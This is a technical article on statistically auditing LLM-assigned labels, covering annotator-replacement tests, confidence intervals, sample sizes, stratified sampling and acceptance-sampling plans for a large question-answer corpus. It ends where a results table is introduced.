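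To save money, many developers adjudicate only the items that the pipeline and the person labelled differently. This favours the pipeline, because its score rises whenever the adjudicator chooses its label, while items that both gave the same wrong label are never reviewed and still count as correct.

Suppose the pipeline mislabels 18 of the 900 resolved pairs and the person mislabels 45, including nine that the pipeline also gets wrong. They disagree on 45 pairs, nine where only the pipeline is wrong and 36 where only the person is, so agreement is 95%. A flawless adjudicator who reviews those 45 pairs finds the pipeline right on 36, which raises its score to 891 of 900, or 99%. Its true accuracy is 98%, but the adjudicator never sees the nine errors it shares with the person, so they are counted as correct.

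The size of this bias depends entirely on how many pairs the pipeline and the person both got wrong. If their errors were independent, fewer than one of the pipeline's 18 errors would fall on a pair the person also got wrong, and the final score would be almost exactly right. Somebody has to re-read some of the pairs they agreed on to find out how many errors they share.

Scarinci and colleagues did this for a dataset of 12,726 product descriptions, each paired with a claim such as "colour: silver". A program had generated each description and labelled the claim, and the panel of 21 judges then labelled the same claim. The program's label matched the panel's majority on 88.9% of items, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted these without human review. An expert settled the other 11.1%. If every match is counted as correct, the program's labels were 92.6% accurate.

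An expert then checked 400 of the matches and rejected 12. All 12 were among the 300 items on which the judges' votes were split; the votes on the other 100 were unanimous. When split and unanimous items are weighted by how common each was, 2.37% of the accepted labels were wrong, which lowered the program's accuracy to 90.5%. Scarinci and colleagues also report that the panel agreed with experts on 95.0% of items, but that figure also counts every match as correct. The same adjustment would lower it to about 93%.

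A second expert relabelled the 400 items without seeing the earlier labels and agreed with the first expert on 395. The paper reports that the second expert rejected only five of the panel's labels, but anyone who agreed with the first expert on 395 items must have rejected at least seven. Because these counts are hard to reconcile, the 2.37% is best read as a rough figure.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports that people who verify a model's labels tend to confirm any plausible suggestion. Adjudication should therefore also be blind, with the two labels shown in random order and no indication of which came from the pipeline.

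### Is the model as good as an annotator?

If the human labels are imperfect, a developer can set a more modest goal and test whether the model does as well as one of the human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a six-step procedure for this.

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and so does the model.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the model's label, and the share who gave the left-out person's label.
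3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract an allowance ε from the person's rate, because human labels cost more. The recommended ε is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then shows whether the model's rate is significantly above the reduced one.
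5. Repeat for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt. Results also varied within tasks. In one set of skin-lesion images, for example, every model tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

The allowance can make the test lenient when the task is easy. Suppose an expert is wrong on two of 100 pairs and the model on eight others, while the remaining experts are right every time. The model does at least as well as the expert on 92 pairs, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 98. The gap of 0.06 is well within the 0.2 allowed for experts, so the model wins although it makes four times as many errors. It would not win with an allowance of 0.1.

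The test also needs the same people to label every item, which is rarely how crowd work is organised. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, to remove this requirement. Each round of the test draws items at random, with repeats allowed, and picks three of the human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, swaps one label per item for the model's, and computes alpha again. The permitted loss is

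margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

so disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If human alpha is 0.80, the mixed panel may drop to 0.78. After 300 rounds, the model passes if the loss stayed within the margin in at least about 95% of them.

This test is much stricter on easy tasks because the margin shrinks as people agree more. If three experts each err on 2% of pairs, replacing one of them with a model that errs on 8% would roughly double the disagreement in the panel. To stay within the margin, the model could err on at most about 2.6% of pairs, assuming independent errors.

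| | Alternative Annotator Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels the items | The same three or more people | Any three or more people per item |
| What it compares | The model and each person, against the rest | Agreement with and without the model's label |
| Permitted loss | Fixed at 0.1 to 0.2, by type of annotator | 10% of human disagreement |
| Items usually needed | 50 to 150 | About 100 |

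When each model used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95 of the 201 pairings. Part of that increase probably comes from having several attempts. All the models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90 and the best model lowered the panel's alpha to 0.61.

The CIFAR-10H dataset contains small photographs whose true labels are known, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts. The average person labeled 94% of the images correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did, so the test seems to work as designed.

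But a model that passed by only matching the typical annotator on CIFAR-10H would still be wrong 6% of the time, or on 54,000 of the 900,000 resolved pairs. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong on about 1% of pairs if their errors were independent, so a developer who replaces the whole panel with a single passing model may end up with several times as many errors.

Both tests also fail to detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge for AltRA-Test. In the Alternative Annotator Test, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the highest possible score, even when the majority is wrong. A pass also means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations of AltRA-Test, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where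 alpha is at least 0.2.

### Labels without a single right answer

All the arithmetic above assumes that each item has one true label. Munir and colleagues object that annotators often disagree because they have different experiences, and that a majority vote erases this information. In studies they review, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group, and men's ratings of how safe a street felt did not reflect risks that women perceived. A model such as Dawid–Skene could treat a woman who consistently disagrees with a mostly male group as an unreliable annotator.

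For questions like these, h has no clear meaning, and a high score against the majority can hide poor performance for everyone else. Omar and colleagues found an example in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, where four models passed AltRA-Test against the whole pool of annotators. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

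Still, a good deal of disagreement comes from error rather than differing perspectives, as when the annotator of hardware photographs changed 16% of the labels on a second viewing. Klie and colleagues point out that people can often tell a particular label is wrong even when an item has no single true label. Most of the million answers can be judged this way. For those that depend on values or taste, the developer should keep each person's label, not just the majority's, and report agreement by group where the groups are large enough.

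### Checking labels without people

Hansen proposes doing without human labels, arguing that they are subjective, inconsistent and expensive. In this approach, a good label should help a model reconstruct the text. For example, if a model labels a news item "negative", it then writes many new passages on the same topic with a negative tone, and a second program measures how similar in meaning they are to the original. The label counts as valid unless the original is clearly less similar to these passages than they are to one another.

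Since the model is partly checking its own work, Hansen adds two conditions. When the model labels the passages it generated, it has to recover the label each was written for, at least 90% of the time in Hansen's experiments. Passages written for different labels also have to be clearly different. These conditions rule out a model that writes negative text whatever the label.

The method gave sensible results on five financial texts. Labels of "positive", "neutral" or "negative" passed for all five. On a five-step scale, two texts were labeled "mostly negative", but the model recovered that label from its own passages only 5–7% of the time. The method also rejected a wrong label that said a bank's filing discussed investments. It rejected some reasonable labels too, and Hansen considers it conservative.

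In a larger trial on sentences from financial news, 82% of the model's labels passed the test where the human annotators had all agreed, and 68% passed where they had not. The model matched the human labels on 92% of sentences in the first group and 65% in the second. Whenever the two differed, the annotators had chosen "neutral", and many of the model's labels in these cases passed the test. Hansen suggests that the model's labels reflect implications for share prices that the annotators missed. That may be so, but the trial cannot show who was right without a third source of evidence.

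Hansen acknowledges that the method would miss one kind of error. A model could label positive text negative and negative text positive, and make the same swap when writing. Hansen thinks this is very unlikely, and for sentiment it probably is, but the equivalent error is common in factual answers. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will label that answer "correct" and will also produce it when asked for a correct answer. The similarity measure would not help much, because "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" are nearly the same sentence. Hansen's method suits labels that describe a text's qualities, such as tone or topic, but to find out whether an answer is true, the developer still needs a person who knows the answer or a source that contains it.

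## How should an audit sample be drawn, and how large must it be?

Suppose the developer finds reviewers who do know the answers. They check 1,000 of the 900,000 resolved pairs and find that the pipeline labelled 980 correctly. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this proves little if nobody knows how the 1,000 were picked. The pipeline's accuracy on all 900,000 could be anything from 0.1%, if every unchecked label is wrong, to 99.998%, if every unchecked label is right.

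Random selection narrows that range. If every pair has a known chance of selection, probability theory gives a limit on how far the sample is likely to differ from the rest. An audit sample is a set of items that people draw this way and then check.

### Intervals for a small error rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

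p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the share of errors in the sample and n is the number of items. For two errors in 100 items, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. For no errors, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if a few clean items proved the whole corpus perfect. The formula takes its uncertainty from the sample's own error rate, so a sample that happens to contain too few errors also looks too precise.

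A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate how often the 95% Wald interval contains a true error rate of 0.5%. The figure rises to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. About 15% of 592-item samples contain exactly one error, and the interval from such a sample ends just below 0.5%.

Two other intervals avoid the problem. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, comes directly from the probabilities of each possible count. With two errors in 100, its lower limit is 0.2%, the error rate at which two or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is 7.0%, the rate at which two or fewer would turn up equally rarely.

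Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. For X errors and z = 1.96, this gives

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

In terms of accuracy, the three methods compare as follows.

| Labels found correct | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
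| 98 of 100 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% | 93.0–99.8% |
| 980 of 1,000 | 97.1–98.9% | 96.9–98.7% | 96.9–98.8% |
| 100 of 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% |

A developer who reports 98% accuracy from 100 checks may have a pipeline that mislabels anywhere from one item in 500 to one in 14.

Statisticians disagree about which of the better intervals to use. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", because it contains the true rate more often than the stated 95%, and they recommend Wilson's for small samples. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, prefer the exact interval for checking labels and accept that using it means slightly more checks than necessary.

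The choice between the two intervals matters little for an audit, because their upper limits for the error rate are nearly the same, and the audit uses the upper limit to judge whether labels are good enough. When a corpus is almost free of errors, the true coverage of Wilson's interval can fall to about 84%, but it then misses by overestimating the error rate, which is safer than underestimating it.

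If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n items, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of drawing n items without an error when the true error rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. To put the error rate below 2% with 95% confidence, reviewers need 149 items with no errors, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 4.9%. One error among the 149 raises the limit to 3.1%.

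This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk is that of underestimating the error rate. The exact interval in the table allows only 2.5% for that risk, and would need 183 error-free items to reach the same limit. Yi found no errors in the 60 fields checked from the French directories. If Yi picked those fields at random, the one-sided upper limit on the error rate is 4.9%.

### How many items to check

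To estimate an error rate of about p to within a chosen half-width d, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an error rate of 2% and a half-width of one percentage point, it gives 753 items. Halving the half-width quadruples the number.

| Expected error rate | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 1,521 |
| 2% | 753 | 3,012 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 7,299 |
| 10% | 3,457 | 13,830 |

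This formula uses the Wald interval, so it slightly overstates the precision of the estimate. If reviewers find errors in 15 of 750 items, or 2%, the exact interval runs from 1.1% to 3.3%. Keeping the upper limit within one point of 2% takes about 1,100 items.

Many studies use a sample of around 384 items, which the formula gives for p = 0.5 and a half-width of five points. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a study of recurring faults in programs that call language models, arrived at its 381 hand-labelled files this way. Assuming p = 0.5 is cautious when the rate is unknown, because it gives the largest sample for a given half-width. But a half-width of five points is too wide for a pipeline whose error rate is supposed to be 2%. At that rate, 381 items would give about ±1.4 points, which is still too wide to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.

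The formula also needs a guess at p before any items are checked. If the guess is 2% and the truth is 5%, 753 items give ±1.6 points instead of ±1. A small pilot sample can improve the guess. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues cite the need for a guess as one reason to consider accept-or-reject plans, which need fewer checks but do not estimate the error rate.

The size of the corpus hardly affects the result. For a corpus of N items, the corrected sample size is

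n′ = n / (1 + (n − 1)/N)

Correcting for corpus size reduces the 753 items to 430 for a corpus of 1,000, 700 for 10,000, 747 for 100,000 and 752 for a million. Precision depends on how many items people check, and the share of the corpus they cover matters only when it is large. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) used language models to screen 19,405 records of scientific papers for work on decision trees, a type of predictive model, and had a person check 1,000 of them. Although that is about one record in 19, the correction would narrow the margin of error by less than 3%.

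The number of checks needed grows with the number of separate claims. If the million pairs come from 20 sources and the developer wants each source's error rate to within one point, that takes about 750 checks per source, or 15,000 in all. The same problem arises in a pipeline with several steps. Veskoukis and Kalles also used their audit sample of 1,000 records to check later steps, but only 596 of the 19,405 papers passed the third filter. If the sample was typical of the rest, only about 31 of its records would have got that far. A developer who needs a firm figure for a late step should draw a fresh sample from the items that reached it.

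A larger sample reduces only random sampling error. If the true error rate is 2% and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the correct labels, the measured error rate will approach about 4% as they check more items.

### Dividing the corpus before drawing

The simplest design is a simple random sample, in which every item has the same chance of selection. The developer shuffles the list of resolved pairs with a recorded random seed and takes the first 1,000. Shuffling matters because files are often sorted by source or date, so the first 1,000 rows of the original file may not be representative. The developer can extend the sample later by taking the next pairs in the shuffled list. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses fixed shuffles within groups of items to draw samples of 100, 200, 400 and 450 labels, each containing the one before.

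In stratified sampling, the developer first divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and then draws at random within each. The label the pipeline gave, the item's source and the model's confidence can all define strata, because they are known for every item before anyone checks it. If stratum h holds a share W_h of the corpus and reviewers find an error rate p̂_h in its sample, the estimate for the whole corpus is

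p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

and its variance is

Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h² / n_h

where N_h is the number of items in the stratum, n_h is the number checked and S_h² is about p_h(1 − p_h).

There are three common ways to divide the checks among strata. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Proportional allocation gives each stratum a number in proportion to its size. Neyman allocation makes n_h proportional to W_h × S_h, so strata that are larger or have error rates closer to 50% get more checks. This gives the smallest variance.

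Suppose the pipeline is confident about 810,000 of the resolved pairs, where 0.5% of its labels are wrong, and unsure about the other 90,000, where 15.5% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 2%. With 1,000 checks, the designs compare like this:

| Design | Confident pairs checked | Unsure pairs checked | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 900 | About 100 | ±0.87 points |
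| Proportional | 900 | 100 | ±0.82 points |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | ±0.64 points |
| Neyman | 637 | 363 | ±0.62 points |

Neyman allocation is as precise here as a simple random sample of nearly 2,000 pairs. The gain depends on how well the strata separate right labels from wrong ones. If the developer divides the pairs by predicted label instead, Neyman allocation only reduces the margin to ±0.80 points at the running example's error rates.

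Equal allocation can be much worse than not stratifying, although it does well in this table. Choi and colleagues tested the three allocations on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of them correctly and gave its confidence in each answer. They divided the answers into at most five confidence bands, simulated an audit of 200 answers 5,000 times for each allocation, and compared the estimates with the known accuracy. The typical error (root mean square) was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman.

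A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional strata did slightly better than that, and equal allocation did much worse, with 200 checks giving only as much precision as about 75 simple random ones. Most answers fell into one or two bands, so equal allocation put many of the checks in bands that held few answers. The two-group example differs because its small stratum contains most of the errors, which justifies the extra checks there.

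The experiment also shows that a model's confidence can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Most of the models were overconfident, but the estimates had almost no bias because confidence was used only to sort the answers into bands, and answers were then drawn at random within each band.

Proportional allocation is a sensible default because it needs no knowledge of the error rates and will almost never do worse than a simple random sample. Neyman allocation needs each stratum's error rate, which is what the audit is supposed to find out. The 2.41 comes from a version that used the true rates. For real audits, Choi and colleagues describe a procedure in two stages:

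1. Draw a pilot of 10 items from every stratum.
2. Estimate each stratum's accuracy as (correct + ½) / 11, so that a clean pilot doesn't imply zero variation.
3. Divide the remaining checks by Neyman's rule, using these estimates.
4. For each stratum, count the pilot items as they are and apply the second sample's accuracy only to the items outside the pilot.

The last step matters because the pilot's results determine how many checks each stratum gets next, so simply pooling the two samples can bias the estimate.

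A pilot of 10 items per stratum is too small when errors are rare. In the stratum with 0.5% errors, the pilot would contain no errors 95% of the time, and step 2 would then estimate the error rate at 4.5%. The developer would assign far too many of the remaining checks to the confident pairs, which would bring the sample close to proportional allocation. A pilot of 100 per stratum would come much closer to the right division.

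In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues compared several ways to stratify an audit sample for models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. The label the model had assigned was the best single predictor of whether it was wrong, ahead of the probability the model gave to that label. They then simulated audits that added one item at a time until the margin of error reached 0.05. When estimating the average size of the model's errors, they needed 12–76% fewer human checks if they stratified by label alone than if they used simple random sampling. Stratifying by both label and probability reduced the number of checks by up to 86%, from 824 to 115.

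The largest savings may come partly from stopping too early. Merlo and colleagues used the Wald interval to decide when to stop checking, and it shows no uncertainty for a stratum whose few checked items all have the same error. Such strata are more likely when 115 checks are spread over six strata.

Adding strata did not always reduce the number of checks either. For one model, the number rose from 818 with five strata to 879 with seven. Stratifying also raised the number for one model from 1,298 to 3,025 when the goal was to estimate Cohen's kappa on a collection where over 85% of the items had the same label. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the lopsided strata, because their formula for kappa requires a fair number of checks in each stratum.

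Kim finds a smaller benefit in a design that combines human and model ratings. In an example with two strata, the model's ratings accounted for 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other. Varying the share of human reviews between the strata reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. The reduction was largest when the model was much more reliable in one stratum than in the other.

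### Oversampling a rare class and weighting it back

A developer may want to check more examples of a rare class than a simple random sample would contain, for example to learn how often the pipeline wrongly rejects good answers. Only 98,000 of the 900,000 resolved pairs are labeled "incorrect", so a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 109 of them. The developer can instead check 500 pairs with each label.

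Each result then needs a weight of N_h/n_h, the inverse of the item's chance of selection. Each checked pair labeled "correct" stands for 802,000/500 = 1,604 pairs, and each one labeled "incorrect" stands for 196. With the error rates from the running example, reviewers would find about 6 wrong labels in the first group and 41 in the second.

| | Without weights | With weights | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
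| Error rate | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of incorrect pairs that the pipeline accepts | 1.3% | 9.7% | 10% |

Without weights, the pipeline's overall error rate looks more than twice as high as it is, and its most harmful kind of error looks almost eight times rarer than it is. Precision is the same with or without weights, because it concerns only the pairs that the pipeline accepted, which all have the same weight.

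Oversampling one group also leaves fewer checks for the other. Here, the estimate of accepted wrong answers is very imprecise because it is based on six errors, each representing 1,604 pairs. A developer who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out of a training set should use more of the checks on accepted pairs.

### Faults that spoil an audit

An interval describes the corpus only if the sample is random and the reviewers judge it fairly. Audits go wrong in several ways that don't show up in the calculation.

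**Checking only flagged or disputed items** is an efficient way to find errors, but it does not measure how common they are overall. If reviewers check only the 90,000 pairs the pipeline labeled with low confidence, they will find an error rate of 15.5% but learn nothing about the 4,050 wrong labels among the confident pairs.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of short sentences in 11 languages, labelled for what they imply about the speaker, such as being a child or a vegetarian. To find labels worth revising, they sampled about two sentences where a model disagreed with the original label for every one where it agreed. They describe the result as a challenging benchmark, not an unbiased sample.

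The selection greatly affects scores. On the selected sentences, no model had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, above 0.45 for the label "child". On the larger test set the sentences came from, the score exceeded 0.7, although most of that set still had its original, noisier labels.

The remedy is to include undisputed items as well, because no weighting can recover the overall error rate if nobody checks them. The developer can draw disputed and undisputed items at random from their own strata, then use weights to estimate the overall rate.

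Checking 20 questions from the same document gives less information than checking 20 from different documents, because one misleading document may cause several errors. If reviewers check m questions per document and errors within a document have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of questions checked divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 691 sentences in the human-labelled part of HarmThoughts are probably not independent, because they come from only 13 pieces of reasoning. If the correlation within each piece (ρ) were just 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 110 independent sentences.

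Drawing single items at random from the whole corpus avoids this, even if errors cluster. If reviewers have to read whole documents, the developer should draw many documents and calculate the interval from the differences between documents. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues similarly recommend sampling at least whole sentences for labels on words or phrases, and whole images for labels on objects in pictures.

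If reviewers see the machine label, defer to it and so miss a third of the errors, a true error rate of 2% will look like 1.3%. Gao and colleagues revealed model outputs only after annotators had made their own judgments. If the sample is stratified, the developer should also mix the strata before giving items to reviewers, who may be more critical of a batch they know contains the doubtful cases.

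An audit that reuses the items on which the prompt was tuned will overstate the prompt's accuracy, because a developer who tries several prompts on the same items tends to pick one that was lucky on them. If ten prompts are each wrong on 2% of pairs, with independent errors, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them gets everything right on a test of 100 pairs. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is always in the chosen prompt's favor.

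Gao and colleagues refined their prompts on one part of their data and reported scores on another. They also wrote the examples in their prompts by hand instead of copying them from the dataset. For the million pairs, the developer should fix the prompt before drawing the audit sample. If the audit leads to another change in the prompt, the checked pairs become tuning data, and the next audit needs new pairs.

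The pipeline may change after the audit because a model provider updates a model, or because somebody edits the prompt or adds a new source of questions. In their survey of dataset papers, Klie and colleagues count stability as a basic requirement of quality, meaning that similar items get similar labels whether they come early or late in the process. Veskoukis and Kalles kept versioned prompts, logged the model's name, version, settings and time of use, and published the stored outputs.

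Storing the outputs is the most useful of these precautions, because an audit of stored labels remains valid whatever happens to the model later. New labels need their own audit, so a pipeline that runs continuously needs a small random sample checked from every batch.

After a small change, the developer can run the new version on the same pairs and count how many labels differ. If 9,000 of the 900,000 labels change, the error rate can't have changed by more than one percentage point, and a random sample of the changed labels will show whether it rose or fell.

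## Can a batch be accepted or rejected with fewer checks?

Often the developer only needs to decide whether to use a batch's labels or send them back, and doesn't need to know its error rate. In acceptance sampling, people check a random sample from the batch, and the developer accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of errors.

The method comes from manufacturing. Klie and colleagues, who proposed it for data annotation in 2024, trace it to a 1943 paper on continuous production by the engineer H. F. Dodge. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Dodge's plan, in which an inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are sound, then checks only a fraction, and goes back to checking every unit after finding a defect. This would suit a pipeline that labels new items every day. The version for separate batches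 appeared earlier, in Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929).

### Setting up a plan

The developer first chooses two error rates and two risks:

- **The acceptable error rate, p_a:** a batch this good should nearly always pass.
- **The unacceptable error rate, p_r:** a batch this bad should rarely pass.
- **The producer's risk, α:** the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate is exactly p_a.
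- **The consumer's risk, β:** the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is exactly p_r.

Between p_a and p_r is the indifference zone, where the developer can live with either decision. The plan itself consists of a sample size n and a critical count c, the largest number of errors that still lets the batch pass. If X is the number of errors in the sample, n and c have to satisfy

P(X ≤ c, if the error rate is p_a) ≥ 1 − α

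P(X ≤ c, if the error rate is p_r) ≤ β

When the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch, both probabilities come from the binomial formula, which NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes as

P(X ≤ c) = Σ n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c.

A program searches for n and c because no formula gives them directly. It starts at c = 0 and finds the smallest sample size that keeps β low enough and the largest that keeps α low enough. If the smallest is bigger than the largest, no sample size meets both limits, so the program tries the next c.

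Suppose the developer will accept 2% wrong labels but not 5%. (The right limit depends on what the labels are for.) The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% for α and 10% for β as the customary risks. The search then goes like this:

| Errors allowed (c) | Smallest sample that keeps β to 10% | Largest sample that keeps α to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 282 | 273 |
| 10 | 306 | 310 |

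Every count from 0 to 9 fails. The plan is therefore to check 306 pairs and accept the batch if at most 10 labels are wrong. The chance of passing falls as the true error rate rises:

| True error rate | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | over 99.9% | 95% | 69% | 32% | 10% | 2% |

The limit of ten errors in 306 is 3.3%, well above the acceptable 2%, because a sample can by chance have a higher error rate than its batch. A developer who rejected every batch with more than 2% errors in the sample would reject 41% of batches with exactly the acceptable error rate.

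If the million pairs come from 20 sources and each source is a batch, the plan takes 6,120 checks, compared with about 15,000 to estimate each source's error rate to within one point. Dividing by source makes sense because a batch should be fairly uniform. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) calls for batches of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time, and it lists "data or records" among the things its plans can cover.

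Annotation teams already accept and reject batches, but they often check a fixed percentage of each batch instead of following a sampling plan. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated video, reviewers inspected 20% of each batch of human annotations, and a different annotator relabelled the whole batch if more than 10% of those inspected were wrong. How well this rule catches bad batches depends on the batch size. In a batch of 50, reviewers inspect 10 annotations, and a batch with a fifth of its labels wrong would pass about 35% of the time. In a batch of 5,000, they inspect 1,000, and a batch with the same error rate would almost never pass.

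Reviewers' own mistakes change a batch's odds of passing. If they wrongly reject 2% of the correct labels, a batch with 2% errors passes the 306-item plan only about a third of the time. If they miss 30% of the wrong labels, a batch with 5% errors passes about half the time.

### What acceptance means

The plan guarantees only that an accepted batch has passed a test that a batch with 5% errors would fail nine times out of ten. Klie and colleagues write that an accepted batch has an error rate below p_a "with a chance of β", but this is wrong because β is the probability that a bad batch passes, not the share of passing batches that are good.

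The share of accepted batches that are good depends on how many good batches the pipeline produces. Suppose 80 of 100 batches are good, with 2% errors, and 20 are bad, with 5%. The plan accepts about 76 of the good batches and two of the bad ones, so fewer than 3% of the accepted batches are bad. If only 20 batches are good and 80 are bad, it accepts about 19 good and eight bad, and 29% of the accepted batches are bad. If all 100 batches have 5% errors, every batch the plan accepts is bad.

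Acceptance also doesn't show that the error rate is below 2%, since batches with 3% errors usually pass. When used to estimate the error rate, 10 errors in 306 checks give a one-sided 90% upper limit of just under 5% by the exact method.

A developer who has people re-read and correct every rejected batch gets a firmer guarantee about the whole collection. If the pipeline's error rate is p, the average rate after inspection is roughly p times the chance of acceptance, because the errors in rejected batches are corrected. For this plan, that average peaks at about 2.1%, when the pipeline's own error rate is around 2.6%. Above that rate the average falls, because more batches are rejected and corrected. But a worse pipeline also requires much more checking. With batches of 10,000 pairs, NIST's formula for the average amount of checking gives about 750 pairs per batch at 2% errors and about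 9,000 at 5%.

### Stopping early

A single sampling plan uses all 306 checks even if the first 20 labels are wrong. Double sampling uses two smaller samples and skips the second if the first decides the result. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares the two designs for batches of 1,000, with an acceptable error rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 5%. The single plan requires 134 checks and allows three errors. The double plan starts with 88 checks, and the batch passes with at most one error and fails with four or more. If there are two or three errors, another 88 items are checked, and the batch passes if the total is at most four. The risk of accepting a bad batch is about 8% under both plans, but the double plan needs about 106 checks on average when the error rate is 1%.

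Sequential sampling goes further by allowing a decision after every item. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the general method. After each check, the reviewer divides the probability of the results so far at an error rate of p_r by their probability at p_a. A wrong label multiplies this ratio by p_r/p_a, which is 2.5 in the example, and a correct one multiplies it by (1 − p_r)/(1 − p_a), or 0.969. The reviewer rejects the batch when the ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to about β/(1 − α).

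Taking logarithms turns these limits into two parallel straight lines, as RAC, a US military reliability center, shows in a guide to the method. With

g = ln(p_r/p_a) + ln((1 − p_a)/(1 − p_r)),

the reviewer accepts after n checks if the number of errors is at most

n × ln((1 − p_a)/(1 − p_r))/g − ln((1 − α)/β)/g

and rejects if it is at least

n × ln((1 − p_a)/(1 − p_r))/g + ln((1 − β)/α)/g.

For 2% and 5%, with the same risks as before, the lines are 0.0328n − 2.38 and 0.0328n + 3.05. In whole errors:

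| Pairs checked | Accept with at most | Reject with at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not yet possible | 5 errors |
| 100 | 0 errors | 7 errors |
| 200 | 4 errors | 10 errors |
| 300 | 7 errors | 13 errors |

A batch can be accepted after 73 pairs at the earliest, if none has an error, and each error delays acceptance by about 30 pairs. Four errors in the first 28 pairs are enough to reject the batch.

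By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 104 checks on average at a true error rate of 1%, 164 at 2% and 146 at 5%. The average is highest in the indifference zone, at about 228 checks for a true rate of 3.3%, because the error count rises at the same slope as the two lines and can stay between them for a long time. That average is still below 306, but a single audit can take far more than 306 checks.

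The usual remedy is a cap on the number of checks. Klie and colleagues stop once they have checked as many items as the single sample would contain, then decide by that sample's critical count. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) warns that a cap usually distorts the two risks, so its published plans are designed with the cap included. ISO also requires people to choose the type of plan before inspection begins and forbids switching midway. A reviewer who starts a single sample and stops early when the running total looks good is not doing sequential sampling, because nobody has set stopping lines that control the risks.

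ISO lists several drawbacks for manufactured goods, such as the cost of drawing items at different times and tests that take days. Few of these matter for question-and-answer pairs, since the next pair is the next row of a shuffled file. But if several reviewers work at once, someone has to keep a shared count in file order.

### Two datasets with known errors

Klie and colleagues tested the plans on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already found. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with names marked as people, places and so on, 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.42%) had at least one error. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 499 of 24,799 labels (2.01%) were wrong. They simulated each audit 1,000 times under strict limits (1% acceptable, 3% unacceptable) and relaxed ones (2% and 5%).

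The table gives the average number of checks needed to accept or reject a batch. The last two rows are instead for estimating the error rate, to within one point under the strict limits and two points under the relaxed ones.

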